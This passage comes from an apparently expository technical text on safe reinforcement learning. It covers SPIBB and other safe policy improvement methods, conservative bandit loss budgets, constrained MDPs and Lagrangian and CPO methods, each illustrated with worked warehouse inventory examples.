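Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 cells in which the agent moves as intended 75 percent of the time. The baseline policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. For each dataset size, from 10 to 10,000 trips across the grid, they generated 100,000 random datasets and measured the average result over all runs and over the worst 1 percent. The greedy method beat the baseline on average but fairly often learned a disastrous policy, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the log contained only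 one or two examples of them, and a single lucky result could lead the greedy method to choose such an action. SPIBB's average over the worst 1 percent of runs was at or above the baseline, except for slight losses with a low threshold and only ten trips.

When a random policy collected the data instead, the greedy method became safe with 100 trips. This suggests that much of the danger comes from the baseline policy's narrow range of actions, and that a little planned variation in the logged actions can help more than a longer log.

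SPIBB is most useful when the baseline policy is already good. In randomly generated MDPs with a strong baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1 percent of runs. With a weak baseline, almost any change was an improvement, and the greedy method did better because SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. A warehouse whose planners have refined their rules for years is closer to the strong-baseline case.

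Laroche and colleagues also tried a neural-network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter. Since position and speed vary continuously, no state occurs twice, so they replaced counts with a score that credits nearby states. Trained on datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, an ordinary neural-network learner did worse than the baseline policy on average. SPIBB beat the baseline policy on average with a threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10 percent of runs with a threshold of 8 or more. The warehouse would also have to decide how much a Monday with 12 units in stock counts as evidence about a Monday with 30. If the score gave too much credit to such loosely similar days, the warehouse would overestimate how much relevant data it had.

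### Softer limits and unrecorded baselines

Treating an action with 49 records so differently from one with 51 is hard to justify. One variant of SPIBB lets the new policy use a marked action less often than the baseline policy does, but never more often. If C had an estimated value of 6 instead of 15, the variant would drop it. The variant has no proof of safety, but it was safer in most of the experiments by Laroche and colleagues. They note that it may be a poor choice if the operation will collect more data later, because it stops trying actions whose early results were poor.

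Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget for each state. Each change in an action's probability uses up the budget in proportion to the uncertainty about that action:

Σ e(x, a) · |π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)| ≤ ε,

where π_b is the baseline policy, e(x, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of records, and ε is the budget.

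In the three-order example, leaving out constants, the errors are 1/√700 = 0.038 for A, 1/√290 = 0.059 for B and 1/√10 = 0.316 for C. SPIBB's shift of 0.70 from A to B would use a budget of 0.70 × (0.038 + 0.059), or about 0.068. With the same budget, the exact soft method would instead move 0.19 from A to C, raising C's probability from 0.01 to 0.20, because the estimates show a larger gain per unit of budget. If C is really worth 15, the soft method gains 0.95 over the baseline policy, compared with 0.70 for SPIBB. If C is worth 5, the soft method loses 0.95, while SPIBB still gains 0.70. The soft method can therefore explore much more than SPIBB, and the manager has to account for this when setting the budget.

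Nadjahi and colleagues report that their method beat SPIBB in their experiments on both average performance and safety, but its theoretical support is weaker. One theorem limits the loss to εV/(1 − γ), but it covers only policies that improve on the baseline in every state of the estimated model, which in practice means stopping after one round of improvement. Another theorem covers further rounds if uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next, but its bound on the loss grows with the cube of the horizon.

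All these methods need the baseline policy's probabilities, which are hard to obtain when the baseline is a group of human planners. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the log. If planners chose A in 700 of 1,000 cases, the estimate is 0.70. They prove that a safety guarantee relative to the true baseline policy still holds, and in their experiments using the estimate reduced performance only slightly. Their result requires the recorded state to include all the information the planners used to decide.

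In *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vannella and colleagues (2020) applied SPIBB to mobile network antennas. Tilting an antenna down strengthens the signal near the mast, while tilting it up extends coverage but can interfere with neighbouring cells. Operators are reluctant to let an agent experiment with the angle because a bad choice degrades service for everyone in the area. SPIBB learned a better tilt policy from data collected by a safe baseline policy. The experiments ran in a simulated network, so they show that the method suits the problem but not that it would have been safe on a working network.

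### Allowing for drift

A guarantee from logged data applies to the conditions under which the log was collected. If a competitor closes or a supplier changes its delivery days, the new policy may fail even if every calculation was correct. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), first called AlphaInventory, includes an explicit margin for such changes.

In one system, a language model writes a warehouse's ordering rules as short programs, and a simulator replays each rule on past demand. The system calculates how much the rule would have saved compared with a reference rule and subtracts a margin for chance. It may deploy the rule only if the remaining saving is at least ξ, the largest difference the manager expects between savings in the replay and in the coming period. Suppose a rule saves $90 a week in the replay, the margin is $30 and ξ is $40. The remaining saving is $60, so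 the rule passes. Even if chance inflated the replay saving by the full $30 and the coming period reduces it by another $40, the rule still saves $20 a week. If ξ were $70, the warehouse would keep the reference rule because the remaining saving would be too small.

Huang and colleagues prove that if ξ covers the drift, the deployed rule's expected cost is no higher than the reference rule's, with a probability of at least 1 − δ in each period. The chances of failure add up over repeated updates. With δ = 5 percent and monthly updates, the safety of all 12 rules in a year is guaranteed only with a probability of 40 percent. A 95 percent guarantee for the whole year requires a δ of about 0.4 percent per update, which widens the margin for chance.

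The weak point is ξ, which is hard to estimate because logs contain no future data. Huang and colleagues suggest estimating it from past differences between replay results and later results. This works for ordinary changes in demand, but a strike or a supplier's bankruptcy may cause a larger change than any on record. Using only recent data reduces the drift but leaves less data, so the margin for chance must be wider.

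In tests with simulated demand, the rule the system chose beat the best of five classical inventory rules over the following 30 days in 25 of 30 cases. With past sales data from an American retailer, it won in 20 of 30 cases and cut costs by an average of 9.2 percent in those 20. That average excludes the ten cases it lost. Those losses are consistent with the guarantee, which compares the chosen rule with one reference rule selected in advance, not with whichever of the five performed best. A live trial would be needed to show whether the drift margin holds when the rules place real orders.

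### Hidden reasons and repeated tests

More data does not help if the log omits something that influenced both the action and the result. Suppose a planner at the warehouse often hears by telephone whether the coming week will be busy, but nobody records the calls. The planner orders 60 units of the fresh product in 80 percent of busy weeks and 20 percent of slow ones, and 40 units otherwise. Overall, the planner orders 60 units half the time, so an analyst enters a probability of 0.5 for every order.

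In this log, weeks with an order of 60 earned $280 on average and weeks with an order of 40 earned $80. Always ordering 60 would earn $160 a week, $20 less than the planner earns, because it would also mean ordering 60 in all the slow weeks. Importance sampling estimates that it would earn $280. SPIBB would make the same mistake, since the log has plenty of records for both quantities.

The estimate would be right if the log held the planner's actual probability for each decision, which was 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the telephone call. The weights would then correct for most of the large orders having come in busy weeks. This is the best reason to let a computer randomise the orders and record the probabilities, instead of reconstructing them afterwards. If the planner always followed the call, no correction would be possible, because the log would contain no large orders in slow weeks.

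Repeated testing can also make a useless policy look good. If the manager tests 20 useless policies, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. Even a careful manager can make this mistake by adjusting a rejected policy and retesting it on the same held-out weeks until it passes, because after a few rounds those weeks have become training data.

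The proof by Jagerman and colleagues does not limit the chance of deploying a worse policy over the whole run. They allow each of two bounds a 5 percent chance of failing, so the chance of a mistake at any one check is at most 10 percent, but the algorithm checks after every query. The new policy also learns from the same records that the algorithm uses to evaluate it, whereas bounds of this kind normally require a policy chosen independently of the test data.

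Huang and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons. With 60 rounds of search and six starting rules, their formula allows for 125 comparisons, which makes the margin for chance only about 52 percent wider than for one. The correction is valid only if every comparison uses data that did not influence the rule being tested, such as a block of weeks set aside in advance or a new set of simulations. In their main experiments, the language model improved its rules repeatedly on one historical window, which seems to violate this condition. The results on the following 30 days are more convincing because the model had not seen that data.

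A warehouse can apply the same discipline without the mathematics. It can fix the number of candidate policies before looking at the held-out weeks, divide the permitted chance of error among the candidates, and avoid reusing those weeks for later tests.

### Bounds that approve nothing

SPIBB's guarantee can be valid but too weak to use, as the 25-cell grid shows. With a threshold of 20, a discount factor of 0.95 and a δ of 5 percent, the formula's allowance for errors is about 128. The highest possible return is 1, so the allowance is far larger than any possible loss. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million records for each action in each cell. At that threshold, SPIBB would mark every action in any realistic log and return the baseline policy.

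SPIBB's good results with thresholds between 5 and 20 are therefore experimental and don't follow from the theorem. Laroche and colleagues could tell which thresholds were safe by running every policy in the simulator. A warehouse cannot do that, and a threshold of 20 may not suit its products.

Two competing algorithms had the same difficulty. Each includes a final safety test that approves a new policy only if it provably beats the baseline, and both tests failed in every experiment. One of the algorithms always fell back on the baseline when it had fewer than 50,000 trips, even though the grid was small.

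Rare actions also weaken the bounds for importance sampling. The bound that Jagerman and colleagues use contains a term proportional to the largest possible weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline policy's rarest action has a probability of 1 percent, this term alone is 0.086 after 10,000 decisions, so an improvement of 5 percentage points could not pass the test, however consistent the results. If the rarest action had a probability of 10 percent, the term would be 0.0086.

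A manager can calculate such margins before collecting any data. If the warehouse would need ten years of records to confirm a gain of $2 per product a week, it should test something simpler, such as two order quantities instead of ten, or pool products that sell in similar ways. Rejecting every candidate is also risky, because a baseline policy that updates itself from censored sales can get worse while it stays in use.

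Only new actions can fill some gaps in the logged data. The warehouse orders C with a probability of 1 percent, so it gains ten records of C in every 1,000 decisions in that state and needs another 4,000 decisions to reach the threshold of 50 records. To learn sooner whether C is worth 15 or 5, it has to order C more often than the baseline policy does and accept that it may lose money on some of those orders.

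## Setting a loss budget against the baseline policy

Conservative exploration puts a ceiling on those losses. The manager chooses a fraction α, and at every time t the agent's total reward must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline policy would have earned by then:

r₁ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α)(b₁ + … + bₜ) for every t,

where rᵢ is the expected reward of the agent's action in round i and bᵢ is the expected reward of the baseline policy's action. The left side minus the right side is the budget, which must never fall below zero. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, use the example of a fictional company that wants to test new web pages but needs cash for its operations, so it can never be more than 10 percent behind its usual revenue. For this company, α is 0.1.

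Each time the baseline policy acts, it earns b and the requirement rises by (1 − α)b, so the budget grows by αb. An action that earns less than (1 − α)b reduces the budget.

### The warehouse's allowance

The warehouse earns $100,000 a week under the baseline policy, so with α = 0.02 each week adds $2,000 to the agent's loss budget. In week 1, this is enough for trials on 20 products, even if every trial earns nothing. The ε-greedy agent from the first section, which loses $5,000 a week, would break the rule immediately.

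Unused allowance carries over. After 10 weeks on the baseline policy, the allowance for week 11 is $22,000, or 220 products, so that week's profit may fall 22 percent without breaking the rule. After a full year on the baseline policy, the allowance would be $106,000, and the warehouse could earn nothing in week 53 and still be within the rule.

These figures assume that a trial earns nothing at worst, just as the theory restricts expected rewards to between 0 and 1. But real orders can lose money. If a bad order loses $100 where the usual one earns $100, each trial puts $200 at risk, and the first week's allowance covers only 10 products.

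The rule applies to expected profit rather than actual profit, which varies too much from week to week. With a weekly standard deviation of about $6,300, profit would be below $98,000 in about 38 percent of weeks even if the baseline policy made every decision. A manager who applied the rule to actual totals would often stop an agent whose expected profit was within the loss budget.

### How the agent spends the budget

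Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, adds a safety check to the upper confidence bound method. In each round it does the following:

1. Propose an action as ordinary UCB would.
2. Add up a pessimistic account, which counts the baseline policy's average (assumed to be known from long use) for each round in which it acted, and a lower confidence bound for each earlier trial and for the proposed action.
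3. Take the proposed action if this total is at least 1 − α times the baseline policy's earnings up to and including this round. Otherwise, let the baseline policy act.

Suppose the agent keeps proposing a larger order for a batch of 50 products, and we know only that the order should not lose money on average. The other 950 products stay on the baseline policy.

| Week | Pessimistic total if the batch goes ahead | Required total | Who decides the batch |
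|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95,000 | $98,000 | Baseline policy |
| 2 | $195,000 | $196,000 | Baseline policy |
| 3 | $295,000 | $294,000 | Agent |
| 4 | $394,350 | $392,000 | Agent |

For the week 4 figure, we assume that the 50 larger orders in week 3 earned an average of $90 each. An ordinary 95 percent lower bound on their true average is then $43.50, and we use that bound for both batches in the account.

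An ordinary bound is too narrow here, because the agent checks the account every week and a single failure breaks the rule. Wu and colleagues therefore use wider bounds that hold in all rounds at once with a chosen probability. With their simpler formula and a 5 percent chance of failure, the margin after 50 trials is $154, so the lower bound is zero and the batch fails the check in week 4. At an average of $90, the larger orders would earn no credit in the account until there had been about 185 of them. If $90 is the true average, the first batch cost the warehouse $500, but the account records a loss of $5,000.

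This pessimism causes most of the delay. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that checked the rule against the true averages. It had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, while the version that used lower bounds had much more.

Garcelon and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to take the total reward observed in the trials and subtract a single margin for chance, instead of a separate margin for each action. Suppose the warehouse has tried ten alternative quantities 50 times each. With ordinary 95 percent bounds, ten separate margins add up to about $23,300, but a single margin on the total of all 500 trials is about $7,400. The second is to look for a different action that passes the check before falling back on the baseline policy. In week 1, the warehouse could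 try the larger order on 20 products instead of none. Garcelon and colleagues could not prove that these changes reduce regret at a faster rate, but their algorithm did better than earlier ones on synthetic and real data.

### What a smaller α costs

The simplest way to keep the rule, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to run the baseline policy until the budget could cover the learner's worst possible loss over the whole project, and then switch to the learner permanently. If that loss is $200,000, the warehouse has to wait 100 weeks. Conservative UCB can start as soon as the budget covers the next trial. Its safety check adds a fixed amount to the worst-case regret, whereas BudgetFirst multiplies the regret by a factor that grows as α shrinks. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the added amount in the worst case.

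Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the method to problems where trying one action also provides evidence about others. They assume that an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a product's recent demand and shelf life, with unknown weights. The agent finds every set of weights consistent with its data, and it takes the proposed action only if the account would stay within the rule under the least favourable set.

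In their analysis, the baseline policy acts in only a limited number of rounds, however long the agent runs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is proportional to

1 / (αb(αb + Δ)),

where b is the baseline policy's reward per round and Δ is the gap between it and the best policy. Suppose the best policy earns 10 percent more than the baseline. Reducing α from 10 percent to 2 percent then raises the limit about eightfold, and halving it again to 1 percent a little more than doubles it. A smaller α hurts in two ways, since each week on the baseline policy adds less to the budget and the agent has less room for error in every trial.

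Kazerouni and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 100 actions and 40,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The baseline policy always took the tenth-best action. Their cautious agent never broke the rule, whereas the ordinary version broke it in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. The cautious agent's average regret per round later approached the ordinary agent's, but this took longer when α was smaller.

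A similar result holds when the agent sees no profit figures, only which of two items a user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) concludes that over long horizons the loss due to the safety constraint is negligible compared with the loss due to learning. However, its safety rule counts only the better of the two items shown, so it does not limit how bad the other can be.

### Limits on each episode

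A cumulative rule suits a business that can offset a bad week against earlier good ones. It is unsuitable when each period has to be acceptable on its own, as with a robot that could damage itself in a single walk. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the expected reward of every episode to stay above a threshold. If the warehouse treated each week as an episode with a threshold of $98,000, the agent could risk $2,000 in week 11, the same as in week 1. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) is stricter and applies the limit to every round.

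Without savings, the agent has to explore within each episode's allowance. Li and colleagues' StepMix algorithm does this by constructing policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps of an episode and the new policy afterwards. It finds the earliest switch that passes a pessimistic check, then sometimes switches one step earlier, with a probability that uses up the remaining allowance.

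Their other algorithm, EpsMix, randomly chooses between the two policies at the start of each episode. If the new policy would earn at least $70,000 a week and the warehouse uses it with a probability of 1/15, the expected profit is at least $98,000 a week. But in a week when the new policy runs, profit could fall by 30 percent, more than the 22 percent that the cumulative rule allowed in week 11. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy EpsMix selects may be below the threshold. A warehouse with many products can reduce this problem by using the new policy for one fifteenth of them every week, provided that the products do not affect one another.

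In the bound for StepMix, the main extra term is proportional to 1/κ², where κ is the loss allowed per episode. The best possible term under a cumulative rule is proportional to 1/(κ(κ + Δ)). With κ at 2 percent of the baseline's reward and Δ at 10 percent, the StepMix term is six times as large. This compares a guarantee for one algorithm with a theoretical minimum for another rule, so the actual difference may be smaller.

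In small experiments, using a random environment with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, both algorithms found the best policy without breaking the limit in any of the settings tested, while an unconstrained learner broke it early. The two algorithms also worked with a baseline policy learned from 5,000 or 8,000 logged episodes, but at one episode a week, collecting 5,000 would take about 96 years.

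### When the agent changes the state

In a bandit problem, the baseline policy earns its usual reward whenever the agent switches back to it. This is no longer true if the agent's actions change the state. Suppose the agent orders 400 units of a product that sells 10 a week, and then the baseline policy takes over. It starts with excess stock that it would never have ordered. Its profit may be below normal for months, so switching back to it may not rebuild the budget.

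Nor can the manager compare the two policies step by step, because they would be in different states. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, considered several ways to restate the rule:

- Comparing long-run average rewards ignores what happens while the operation is settling down after a change of policy.
- Comparing actual rewards is impossible to guarantee, because even the best policy can have bad luck.
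- Comparing expected rewards over all the ways the learning process might have gone would require many runs, and the operation has only one.

They settled on a fourth version, which uses the average earnings that the agent's actual sequence of policies would produce from the original starting state. The agent can estimate this from a model of the operation.

The check uses the lowest long-run average consistent with the data for each policy and subtracts an allowance for the state in which the policy started. Suppose a new policy's pessimistic average is $97,000 a week and a bad starting position could cost $5,000. A four-week run could then fall short of the required $98,000 a week by up to $9,000 in total. Four separate one-week runs could fall short by up to $24,000 because each has its own starting allowance, and this excludes a similar allowance for each return to the baseline policy.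 An agent that changes the state should therefore switch policies less often than an agent in a bandit problem.

Garcelon and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated store with room for six items. The baseline policy earned 0.565 per step, and the best policy earned 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, the algorithm always kept to the rule, whereas the unconstrained learner often broke it during the first 15,000 steps. Each step represented a month, so 15,000 steps equal 1,250 years of ordering. The version they tested also re-evaluated old policies with new data, which makes better use of the budget, but their proof of the regret bound does not cover this change.

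The guarantee is weaker than in bandit problems because the number of steps on the baseline policy can grow with the square root of the total number of steps, instead of levelling off. The proof also assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. This assumption does not hold if some actions are irreversible, so a loss budget cannot replace classifying actions by how easily the operation can undo them.

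### Without a model

Modeling every state and action is practical only for small problems. In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) instead check the budget by reweighting past episodes, as in importance sampling. Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, pools episodes from all earlier policies and limits the largest weights, which introduces some bias but makes the estimates less noisy.

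On a grid of 12 cells, COPTIMIST was allowed to lose 10% of the baseline policy's reward (α = 0.1). It never exceeded that budget, though it had more regret than a model-based algorithm. It also stayed within budget in a task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, but there it was allowed to lose half of the baseline's reward (α = 0.5). The researchers also had to cap the margins for uncertainty by hand, because the theoretical ones made learning too slow.

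For larger problems, the researchers used neural networks to estimate each policy's value. These estimates tended to be too high, which made the budget look larger than it was, so they checked against a stricter limit than the real one. With α = 0.2, for example, the agent might have to pass a check at 90 percent of the baseline policy's reward instead of 80 percent. In simulated robot tasks, the resulting agent was safe most of the time, but this version has no safety guarantee, and the results are averages over only three runs.

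### Choosing α and the period

The person accountable for the losses should choose α, preferably by first deciding how much money the operation can lose. If the warehouse can afford to lose $100,000 in a year in which the baseline policy would earn $5.2 million, α is about 0.019. The team building the agent has a reason to prefer a larger α, because it speeds up learning.

A percentage budget allows the total loss to keep growing. At α = 0.02, the warehouse can lose up to $104,000 in one year and $1.04 million in ten. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected total loss to an amount that grows with the logarithm of time. Ignoring constants, that limit would rise by only about 58 percent from the end of year one to the end of year ten.

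The manager also has to decide how often to apply the rule. In their bandit paper, Garcelon and colleagues suggest checkpoints every few days. The agent may fall behind between checkpoints as long as it catches up by the next one. With a checkpoint every four weeks, the warehouse could try 80 products in week 1 and then rebuild the budget by using the baseline policy for three weeks. The rule adds less regret when checkpoints are rarer. However, if the manager stops the trial after week 1, the warehouse is left with the full $8,000 loss.

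A weekly floor can be combined with the cumulative rule. If expected profit must also be at least $95,000 in every week, the agent can try at most 50 products in week 11, even though it has saved enough for 220. Either limit affects how quickly the agent can learn.

### Estimating what the baseline would have earned

Much of the theory assumes that the baseline policy's earnings are known, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) treats them as a constant. Past records give a good estimate at first, but it becomes less reliable as demand and prices change. The manager can keep the estimate up to date by leaving a random group of products on the baseline policy.

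Suppose the warehouse reserves 100 products for this purpose. After ten weeks, their average profit has a standard error of about $6.30. If that average is $100, the 95 percent lower and upper bounds are about $90 and $110. If the manager used the lower bound for what the baseline policy earned and the upper bound for what it should have earned, the warehouse would fail the check even if it had run no trials.

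Kazerouni and colleagues avoid this by rearranging the rule so that, where the baseline policy ran, the same unknown amount appears on both sides and mostly cancels out. The uncertainty then matters mainly for the products in the trial. With 50 products in the trial and no savings, each would need a pessimistic average of $60 if the baseline's earnings were known exactly, and about $74 with the bounds above. Estimating the baseline makes the agent more cautious, but it can still explore.

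The comparison group has to be unaffected by the trial. If larger trial orders fill the cold store and leave less room for the other products, the baseline policy will appear to earn less than it would have on its own. The same happens if the baseline policy updates itself from censored sales and gradually orders too little. In both cases the requirement falls, which allows the agent to lose more.

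### Losses that arrive later

The budget counts only losses that appear in the reward, so it could allow many more trials before the lasting loss from a stockout appeared. The stockout could also eventually reduce sales of products in the comparison group, because the same customers buy from both groups. The baseline policy would then seem to earn less, and part of the loss would never count against the agent.

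The fixed charge for each stockout helps here too, because it enters the account immediately. At the catalogue company's figure of $9.56, a trial that could leave five customers without their orders would risk about $148 instead of $100, so the first week's $2,000 would cover 13 products instead of 20.

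## Writing operating limits as constraints

A loss budget covers only what the manager can express as profit. The warehouse also has to keep its cold store cold, stay within its shelves' rated loads and supply its customers. The manager has to turn each of these requirements into a quantity the agent can measure.

### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP adds cost functions and limits to an ordinary MDP. A "cost" here is anything the operator wants less of, and it need not be money. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

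maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every limit i,

where J(π) is the expected return, Jᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i, and dᵢ is the limit on that total. To limit stockouts, the warehouse could record a cost of 1 for every product-week (one product in one week) with a stockout and 0 for every other. The average of these costs is the stockout rate.

If the agent discounts costs the way it discounts rewards, the limit may not mean what the manager intended. With γ = 0.9, a steady stockout rate of 5 percent per week has a discounted total of 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, so the manager might set d at 0.5. But a policy with no stockouts for ten weeks and a rate of 14 percent from then on has about the same discounted total. A manager who cares equally about later customers should limit the undiscounted average instead.

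An average is the wrong measure for some limits. A cold store that spends 23 hours at 2°C and one hour at 26°C has an average temperature of 3°C, and its contents are ruined. The manager could instead require the temperature to stay below 5°C with a stated probability, such as 99 percent in any given hour. That still allows about 88 hours a year above 5°C and does not restrict how warm those hours are. A temperature limit like this should hold at every step, which requires checking each action before the agent takes it.

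The choice of limit also depends on how much the agent controls. It can keep a cooling unit running, but it cannot prevent a week in which customers want more than the warehouse can store. It cannot guarantee zero stockouts at every step, so stockouts need a limit on their average number or their probability.

### Putting a price on stockouts

Suppose the warehouse has two ordering rules. The lean rule holds little stock, earns $110 per product-week and has a stockout rate of 8 percent. The full rule earns $98 and has a stockout rate of 2 percent. The manager limits the average stockout rate to 5 percent. If the lean rule runs in a share p of product-weeks, the average stockout rate is 2 + 6p percent and the average profit is 98 + 12p dollars. The limit allows p to be at most one half, so the best mixture uses each rule half the time and earns $104 per product-week.

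The Lagrangian method finds this mixture by replacing the limit with a price. The agent maximises

profit − λ × (stockout rate − 5),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is in dollars per percentage point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. At a price of $1, the lean rule is worth 110 − 3 = $107 and the full rule 98 + 3 = $101, so the agent chooses the lean rule. At $3, the values are $101 and $107, and it chooses the full rule. Only at $2 are both worth $104, which makes the agent willing to mix them.

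The multiplier also shows what the limit costs. Raising the limit from 5 to 6 percent would let the warehouse run the lean rule in two thirds of product-weeks and earn $106 per product-week, a gain of $2. One percentage point is a hundredth of a stockout per product-week, so the warehouse gives up $200 of profit for each stockout it avoids. The mail-order catalogue lost only $9.56 of later profit per stockout. If the warehouse's customers are similar, its limit is too strict on financial grounds, and the manager needs another reason for it, such as clinics that depend on the deliveries. An agent charged only a fixed $9.56 per stockout would run the lean rule everywhere and break the limit.

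The mixture meets the limit on average, but the warehouse uses a rule that breaks it in half the product-weeks. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the warehouse mixes the rules. If the same 500 products always follow the lean rule, the customers who buy them always face a stockout rate of 8 percent. If all 1,000 products switch between the rules every week, all customers are exposed to the lean rule, and the warehouse averages 80 stockouts one week and 20 the next.

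These arrangements can differ in whether they meet a limit with a stated probability. Suppose the manager wants no more than 60 stockouts in at least 90 percent of weeks, and stockouts are independent across products. With half the products on each rule, the warehouse stays within 60 stockouts in about 94 percent of weeks. With all the products switching rules together, it stays within 60 in only about 51 percent, although the average number of stockouts is the same. If the manager instead requires every rule in use to meet the 5 percent limit, only the full rule qualifies, and the warehouse earns $6,000 a week less than with the mixture.

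### Why the learner swings between the rules

The agent does not know that the right price is $2. It starts with a guess and adjusts it after each week:

new λ = old λ + η × (stockout rate − 5), but never below zero,

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and a starting price of zero, each week of the lean rule raises the price by $0.30. After seven weeks the price is $2.10 and the agent switches to the full rule. That week's low stockout rate brings the price down to $1.80, so the agent switches back, and it continues to alternate every week.

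A delay makes the swings longer. If the agent takes three weeks to respond to a new price, it runs the lean rule for the first ten weeks, while the price climbs to $3. It then runs the full rule for seven weeks, the lean rule for seven, and so on. The average price is close to $2 and the average stockout rate is close to 5 percent, but the stockout rate isn't near the limit in any single week.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed such swings in simulated robots and explained them with control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The usual update to the penalty weight adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The weight keeps rising for as long as the constrained quantity is above its limit, so it is highest just when that quantity has come back down. They added two terms common in thermostats and industrial controllers.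 A proportional term raises the weight as soon as the quantity exceeds the limit, and a derivative term raises it while the quantity is still climbing. The added terms damped the swings and greatly reduced violations in their simulations.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) continues in this direction with a controller that also estimates and corrects for disturbances. It reports less oscillation than earlier methods, again in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with limits that apply in each state separately. A neural network predicts a multiplier for every state, which worsens the instability and can also penalize safe states heavily if they resemble dangerous ones.

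Adjusting the price faster cannot make the warehouse agent settle if it always picks whichever rule looks better, because it then mixes the rules only when the price is exactly $2. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the agent a small bonus for randomness, so that its behaviour changes gradually with the price. With a suitable bonus, the agent might use the lean rule for 60 percent of product-weeks at a price of $1.60 and for 40 percent at $2.40. Small errors in the price then cause small errors in the stockout rate, and both can settle.

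The method also reduces the Lagrange multiplier by a small fraction at every step. This helps stability, but the multiplier can then stay constant only if the constrained quantity remains slightly above its limit. If the weekly reduction is 1 percent and η is 0.1, the stockout rate settles at about 5.2 percent.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks the limit at each change of policy instead of waiting for a price to adjust. In each round, the agent does the following:

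1. Run the current policy and use the results to estimate how a small change would affect both the return and the cost.
2. Find the change that raises the estimated return the most, while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one.
3. Test the change on the collected data, and shorten it until it passes.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) has to keep each new policy close to the previous one because it relies on a bound on how much the expected returns of two nearby policies can differ. According to Stooke and colleagues, this bound guarantees that every policy during training nearly meets the limit. That is weaker than the operator's instruction, which is to meet the limit, and the agent's use of approximations weakens the guarantee further in practice.

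The forecast in step 2 is one approximation, because it treats the cost as changing along a straight line. Suppose cutting the safety stock by 5 units raises the stockout rate from 2 to 3 percent. A straight line predicts 5 percent after a cut of 15 units, but the true rate could be 8 percent if each further cut raises it by more than the last. Smaller steps reduce this error but slow learning.

The estimates also contain errors. A stockout rate of 5 percent measured over 1,000 product-weeks has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 6 percent. The manager can allow for this by giving the agent a limit of 4 percent instead of 5. At the multiplier of $2, this margin costs $2 per product-week, or $2,000 a week for the whole warehouse.

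The extra checks do not guarantee better results than a Lagrangian penalty. Stooke and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which simple Lagrangian methods performed as well as CPO or better. They also note that the search in step 3 takes a lot of computing time.

### Meeting the limits during training

An agent can break its limits for months and still produce a final policy that meets them. The usual constrained MDP requires J_C(π) ≤ d only for the final policy, where J_C is the expected cost and d is the limit. Stooke and colleagues distinguish this from requiring J_C(πₘ) ≤ d for every policy πₘ that the agent uses while learning, which is the requirement a live operation needs. Proofs that Lagrangian methods reach a good final policy typically assume that the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, changes more slowly than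 the policy. The agent may therefore use many policies that break the limit before the multiplier takes full effect.

Many guarantees for the training period are weaker than they sound, because they add up violations with their signs:

Σ (cₜ − d),

where cₜ is the expected cost in period t. An agent that alternates weekly between the lean and full rules is 3 percentage points over the limit in one week and 3 under in the next, so its total is zero. Müller and colleagues prefer to count only the periods above the limit:

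Σ max(cₜ − d, 0).

By this measure, often called strong violation, the same agent accumulates 3 points in each of 26 weeks, or 78 points a year. With 1,000 products, that is 780 more stockouts than the limit allows in those weeks. An agent that instead uses each rule for half the products every week has a strong violation of zero.

Müller and colleagues compared their method with a standard Lagrangian algorithm in simulation, using a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, where the reward conflicted with the limit. The standard algorithm kept breaking the limit for as long as it ran, even though its average violation shrank. Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier faster made the algorithm swing more often but did not make the swings smaller. The new method's swings died down, although the researchers had to tune its settings by hand because the ones from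 their proof worked too slowly.

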